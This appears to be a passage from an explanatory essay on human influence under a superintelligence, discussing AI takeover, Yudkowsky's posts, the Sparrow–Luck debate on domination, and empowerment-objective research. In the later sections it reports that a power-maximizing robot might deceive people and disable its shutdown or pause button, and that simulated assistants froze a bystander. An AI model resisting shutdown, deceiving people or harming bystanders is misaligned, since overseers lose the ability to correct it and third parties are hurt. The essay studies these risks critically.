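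Their influence would stop at the same boundary. In the case of the dam, suppose the company decides to leave the town two of the river's 100 units of water. The council can still vote on which fields get the water, and its vote will affect the harvest. But no vote can get the town more water or stop the company from later deciding to leave it less. Threatening to strike wouldn't help either, because the company doesn't need the townspeople's labor.

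A reserve might even take away some choices that people now make for themselves. If the AI supplied enough energy for eight billion people and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 16 billion people after about 70 years. They could choose to live on half as much energy each or have fewer children, but the AI would decide whether to grant any request for more energy.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about life under such limits. It argues that people inside a superintelligent order could still make their own decisions, just as physics governs everything humans do without coercing their will. This is right about choices the AI leaves alone. If it sets a boundary and ignores what happens inside, people can learn the rules and plan around them, as they do with gravity. But the comparison fails where the AI responds to what people choose. An AI that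 lets humanity develop while nudging it towards the AI's own tastes, another of the supplement's examples, is more like the machine that turned the dial back to 3.

The arrangement could also be fragile. One commenter on the post argued that if people were worth slightly less to the AI than some other use of the same resources, they would die out, quickly or slowly. If they were worth slightly more, the AI might begin to take their opinions into account. But according to the post, a competent AI would guard its own values against drift, so a slight concern for people would last indefinitely. Even if that is true, people's survival would be more secure, but they would have no more say in whether it continued.

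The participants disagree far less about whether people would lose influence than about whether they would die. Greenblatt writes that people would lose their power even if a takeover left them alive. Christiano says that letting AI take over would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he acknowledges that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means that it would be confined in this way. On any of their accounts, people confined to the solar system could hold elections, write laws and raise their children as they liked, but they would have no say in what happened outside it.

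## When a superintelligence holds back on purpose

An AI that barely cared about people might keep them on a reserve. Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that one that cared a great deal could be dangerous too, because it could help so thoroughly that people's own choices no longer affected whether they got what they wanted. No human helper can foresee and arrange every part of another person's life, but a superintelligence might. People might also stop trying once they trusted the help, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

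The AI could hide its help so that people kept trying. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The AI would therefore have to really hold back, and it is hard to say exactly what it should hold back from.

### Gifts and top-ups

In Yudkowsky's money example, the AI's gift of $250 removed the person's influence over their total because the AI would have given more if they had been going to earn less. What matters is therefore the AI's whole policy, including the gifts it would have made in other circumstances. Here are three policies that all satisfy the AI's wish for the person to have at least $1,000,000, compared with no gift at all:

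| Policy | Total if the person earns nothing | Total if they earn $500,000 | Total if they earn $999,750 | Effect of earning one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | $0 | $500,000 | $999,750 | $1 |
| Top up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Give $1,000,000, less half of earnings | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,499,875 | 50 cents |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 | $1 |

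The person has exactly as much influence over the total with the unconditional million as with no gift. A reader of the post suggested testing whether results differ in proportion to how much the person's actions differ, which is much like the last column.

Yudkowsky compares the money example to Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave the second box. Someone who takes only the closed box is treating the prediction as though it depended on their choice.

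Another reader objected that the person still decides a great deal under the top-up policy, because they can work and live as someone who earned a fortune or live in idleness on the AI's money. That is true, since the person has lost influence over their bank balance but kept it over how they spend their days. If they wanted to be rich because of their own work, the top-up still leaves them rich, but it prevents their work from being the reason.

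### Rules instead of favours

Yudkowsky drew his proposed remedy from the law. When judges follow earlier rulings, people can predict what the courts will do, so they can sign contracts and make plans. He hopes a superintelligence would give people improved rules that they could use as they use gravity, and these too would have to be stable and simple enough to understand. He offers such a world as a minimum that any better idea should match. One reader imagined an AI that prevented only the worst things, such as illness, accidental death and asteroid strikes. Another compared the idea to unemployment benefit, and preferred fixed payments under known conditions to an official who decides what would be good for each claimant.

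A different reader doubted that people could understand the rules. "Nobody dies by accident" is easy to state, but no simple law of nature would produce that result. Something would have to recognise accidents and intervene, which might require the intelligence of a mind. People would then live in a world run by an alien mind, even if a friendly one. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. People can predict a human judge fairly well, although a judge's brain is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism.

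This reply works when it is clear which cases a rule covers. Yudkowsky thinks modern law fails the test because nobody can know all of it, and he suggested that the whole law should be short enough for one person to read in a month. Other readers pointed out that short laws leave many cases unclear. Somebody has to decide those cases, and if the AI does, people will again have to ask it for individual favours. Stable rules also keep mistakes in place, a complaint another reader made about the courts.

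The most basic objection was that the AI would still have chosen the rules. One reader wanted fundamental choices, not "choices within a scheme" that an AI had dreamt up. People steer their lives under gravity without having chosen it, but the AI's rules would differ from gravity because the AI could select them after working out what people would do under them. Suppose the guardian of the dam wants the town to grow barley. She can release the water in spring or summer, and she foresees that the farmers will plant barley if it comes in spring and wheat if it comes in summer. She announces a permanent rule that the water will come in spring, and never interferes again. Each farmer is free to plant anything, and the guardian gets her barley. If the farmers had been likely to plant wheat in either case, she would have looked for another rule.

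So stable and understandable rules aren't enough. The AI would also have to choose them without aiming at particular results. One of the voices in Yudkowsky's post comes close to this idea, saying that an AI that predicts the outcome in less detail interferes less, even if it then makes the same gift. This is an odd requirement for a superintelligence, which would have to ignore things it knows or could easily find out. It would also be very hard to check, because the town sees the same rule whether or not the guardian chose it with barley in mind.

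### The Minds of the Culture

*Amputation of Destiny* is about superintelligences that do help whenever people ask. Yudkowsky takes them from Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich interstellar society that has lasted about eleven thousand years. Its citizens live in perfect health for some four centuries, and machines called Minds run their ships and cities. When a citizen asks a Mind how to get something, the Mind provides it. Banks writes that the Culture's good works among less advanced civilisations justify its citizens' easy life. Yudkowsky points out that the Minds could do this work better and faster without the citizens.

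He compares this to *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch. Aslan has gathered an army before they arrive, and he is the one who wins. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without Aslan, and he has the same complaint about the Minds. Even if they never meddled in anyone's life, he would prefer an equally rich and healthy world where people were still the main characters.

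People don't lose influence just because they are less capable than a Mind. Suppose a citizen spends ten years trying to end a famine on a distant planet. If the Minds would have stepped in as soon as she gave up, her work had no effect on whether the famine ended. If they would have let the famine continue, her work saved lives, even though a Mind could have ended the famine in an afternoon. So her work matters more if the Minds are willing to let people starve, but it would be strange to want them to be.

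Yudkowsky would keep superintelligences off people's "playing field" and let people gradually grow more intelligent until they became something like Minds. He also wants the first superintelligence to have no consciousness, partly so that nobody creates a new main character before people have had a say. One commenter objected to the gradual growth because, among billions of people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. To prevent this, the AI would have to restrict one person's intelligence because the others weren't ready.

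Another commenter defended the Culture, arguing that people need the Minds to protect them from usurpers, since human societies have often collapsed because somebody wanted power or military glory. The novels also mention a handful of citizens who always make the right decision, and whom the Minds respect. Protection from usurpers is a good reason for people to want Minds, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that the Minds don't need people. The few infallible citizens partly address it, but not for the billions of other citizens.

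### Power that nobody uses

The guardian could follow all this advice and still have too much power. This objection comes from *republicanism*, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender, Philip Pettit, holds that people are unfree if someone dominates them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes his definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

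Domination in this sense is different from a loss of influence. We test the council's influence over the harvest by asking what would happen if the council chose differently, and the guardian's domination of the town by asking what would happen if the *guardian* wanted something different. If she leaves the gates alone, the council may have complete influence over what the fields produce. But if she would get her way once she came to care about the barley, the council has that influence only because of what she currently wants.

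Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this to the attempt to build a friendly superintelligence. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He expects people to flatter a friendly superintelligence, avoid annoying it, and find it hard to make plans while they wonder how it will react. He concludes that the search for friendly AI is a distraction, and that people who believe superintelligence is possible should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

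Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A God who was all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that no such God exists. Luck expects many people to find that hard to accept, and he thinks the mistake is assuming that people should want as much freedom as possible.

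To support this, Luck imagines two futures in which humanity grows rich, decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other intelligent life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second AI dominates people, yet he thinks it is clearly better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must be able to dominate their children because removing that power would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care.

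The two futures do show that some things are worse than domination, but domination would still reduce people's freedom, as Luck agrees. His argument also requires an AI that interferes only when it should, and he writes that he isn't particularly confident anyone would get one. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. So the two philosophers are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and they mostly disagree about how much freedom is worth compared with what a good master could prevent.

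### Could the guardian tie her own hands?

Perhaps an AI could remove the objection by binding itself never to interfere. Sparrow says it isn't enough for an AI to be certain never to *want* to act against people, because it still could if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He adds that a fixed idea of people's interests might be the wrong one, and that something with hardwired desires might not count as a real agent. The last point seems weak because, as Luck observes, most decent people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents.

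The guardian could bind herself in several ways. She could promise to leave the gates alone, which would help the council plan, but nobody could hold her to it. If she welded the gates open, she would no longer dominate the town through the dam, but she also couldn't save it from a flood. A lock with two keys, one of them held by the council, might be better. The guardian could then close the gates only if the council agreed, so her interference would be under the town's control and Pettit would not call it arbitrary.

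The lock works only if she can't copy the council's key or persuade the council to unlock it. Both conditions are doubtful with a superintelligence, given that AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters in writing. So a commitment answers Sparrow to the extent that something other than the AI's own will enforces it. He says the final safeguard against governments is that citizens can overthrow them. If another AI enforced the commitment, people would have to ask the same questions about that AI.

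### Letting a disaster happen

Suppose the council has to decide whether to build a levee. If the guardian never touches the gates, the town stays dry with a levee and floods without one. If she always closes them in time, the town stays dry either way, so the council's decision makes no difference to whether anyone drowns. People have no influence over whether a disaster happens if the guardian would reliably prevent it. Most people would probably accept that loss gladly. But to preserve all of the town's influence, the guardian would have to let it flood if the council decided not to build the levee.

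If the guardian lets the town flood, the outcome still depends on both her and the council. She could have prevented the deaths by closing the gates, but the council could also have saved the town by building a levee. She hasn't outoptimised the council as long as she would have left the gates alone whatever it decided. Whether she is to blame for the deaths is a separate question.

The answer changes if she decides flood by flood, after working out what each would lead to. Suppose she closes the gates when a flood would ruin something she likes, and leaves them open when it would only ruin something she doesn't. Then everything that happens in the town is something she has chosen to allow, and she steers the town by leaving the gates open as well as by closing them. She can avoid most of this by fixing a rule and announcing it in advance. If her rule is to close the gates whenever a flood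 would kill more than ten people, the council knows that it has lost its influence over large floods and kept it over small ones.

Yudkowsky criticises Aslan for leaving Narnia to the witch for a hundred years, which he calls an awful thing to do, and also for returning to win the war in the children's place. A powerful and kind being would find it hard to avoid both faults, which may be why Yudkowsky would rather have no Aslan.

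Leaving people alone also favours whoever is already strong. If one family seizes the mill and the council chamber and the guardian doesn't intervene, most of the townspeople lose their influence to that family instead of to her. The commenter who wanted protection from usurpers had a similar worry. A guardian who aimed to preserve people's influence would sometimes have to step in, and would need some way to tell when.

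### Making human power the goal

Several researchers have tried to give AI systems this aim directly. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and it can guess wrong. It doesn't need to guess if it instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can change what happens next.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write software. The assistant suggests the longest stretch of code to which another language model assigns a high enough probability, then lets the person continue. Suppose the next three pieces are 99, 97 and 95 per cent likely, and the fourth is only 40 per cent likely because the programmer could go several ways. The chance that the first three are all correct is 91 per cent, but adding the fourth lowers it to 36. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the assistant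 writes three pieces and leaves the fourth. The programmer is spared routine typing that involved hardly any choice, and still makes the design decisions.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot whose only objective is human power, which they measure by the goals a person could reach. In the simplest version, the formula is:

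power in bits = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has squared chances that add up to 2, which gives 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, can achieve any of four goals with a chance of one half. Those squared chances add up to 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring the chances therefore gives the robot a reason to make people's options reliable.

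Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the space. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way, because this let the human reach the most places. The world was very simple and had only one human in it, so the result shows only that the objective can produce helpful behaviour.

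They also worked out on paper what such a robot would do in other situations. It would make commitments, because they program it to assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. If it labels its buttons and binds itself to do what the labels say, people can use the buttons with confidence, which increases their power. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one example, where the person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, it asks twice and then obeys. It would also avoid offering so many options that people choose badly.

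Other results were less welcome. The robot might deceive people about one another's likely behaviour if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it thought it was empowering people a great deal, it might disable its pause button too. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because the robot does these things only when they increase total human power. But disabling the pause button seems a clear failure, because people would then have to rely on the robot's own estimate that they are better off. Sparrow would say that the robot had become their master.

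### The bystander in the corner

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put three simulated agents in a grid of 25 squares: a user, an assistant and a bystander whom nobody had asked the assistant to help. Boxes blocked some of the squares. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. For each type of assistant, they tried 100 random layouts:

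| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses: assistant increases the user's empowerment | Bystander loses: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. The 96 per cent came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, apparently because its movements made the user's goal harder to reach. The assistants that aimed at empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. None of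 the assistants had the goal of harming the bystander. These percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't measure how much the bystanders typically lost.

In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant didn't move the box, because the user never had any reason to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because the trained assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by chance. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would have taken nothing away. The guardian who leaves the gates open in a flood raises the same difficulty. Whether she has reduced the town's influence by doing nothing depends on what we take as the normal state of the gates.

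The obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with 110 layouts. The ordinary empowering assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse at reaching their own goals. The researchers weighted both people equally. They note that nobody knows the right weights, and that an assistant on a real street might have to consider many bystanders it knows little about.

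### Whose last choice?

Heitzig and Potham's robot combines people's power in a way that favours the weak. For each person, it divides 1 by the sum from the power formula, then tries to keep the total of these fractions low. A person with one choice between two certain outcomes contributes 1/2 and a person with no choice contributes 1, so taking away someone's last choice raises the total by 1/2. Giving any amount of extra power to another person who already has at least one such choice can't lower the total by more than 1/2, so the robot never gains by making that exchange.

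The protection is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to exchanges between two people. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 1.5. If the robot takes away the first person's choice by leaving them one option, and gives each of the others eight, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 1.25. The robot prefers the lower total. The formula has a setting that makes it more protective, but gains to enough other people would still outweigh one person's loss. Guaranteeing everyone some choices, whatever others might gain, would require a separate rule.

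In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar way of combining individuals' power into one score from a list of requirements. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave the score unchanged. They also want the robot to protect people without learning what any of them wants, and their working hypothesis is that such a robot could be useful as well as safe.

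One suggestion in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper is directly relevant to Sparrow's objection, though they offer it as a way to make people less dependent on the system. They would force the robot to assume that it has a small chance of turning into a machine that acts at random, or even one that tries to *minimise* human power. Suppose the robot can either do whatever a person asks or teach them to manage without it. Doing what they ask gives the person 1,024 options while the robot is loyal and one if it turns. Teaching them gives them 64 options while it is loyal and 32 if it turns. Using the same fractions, and ignoring changes over time, the robot will prefer to do what the person asks if it puts its chance of turning at one in a thousand, but will prefer to teach them if it puts that chance at one in twenty.

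A robot built this way would have a reason to give people power that doesn't depend on its goodwill. The value of this would depend on whether people could keep their 32 options if a superintelligence turned on them. The robot would have to estimate this itself, and if it concluded that they would lose everything either way, it would go back to being a servant.
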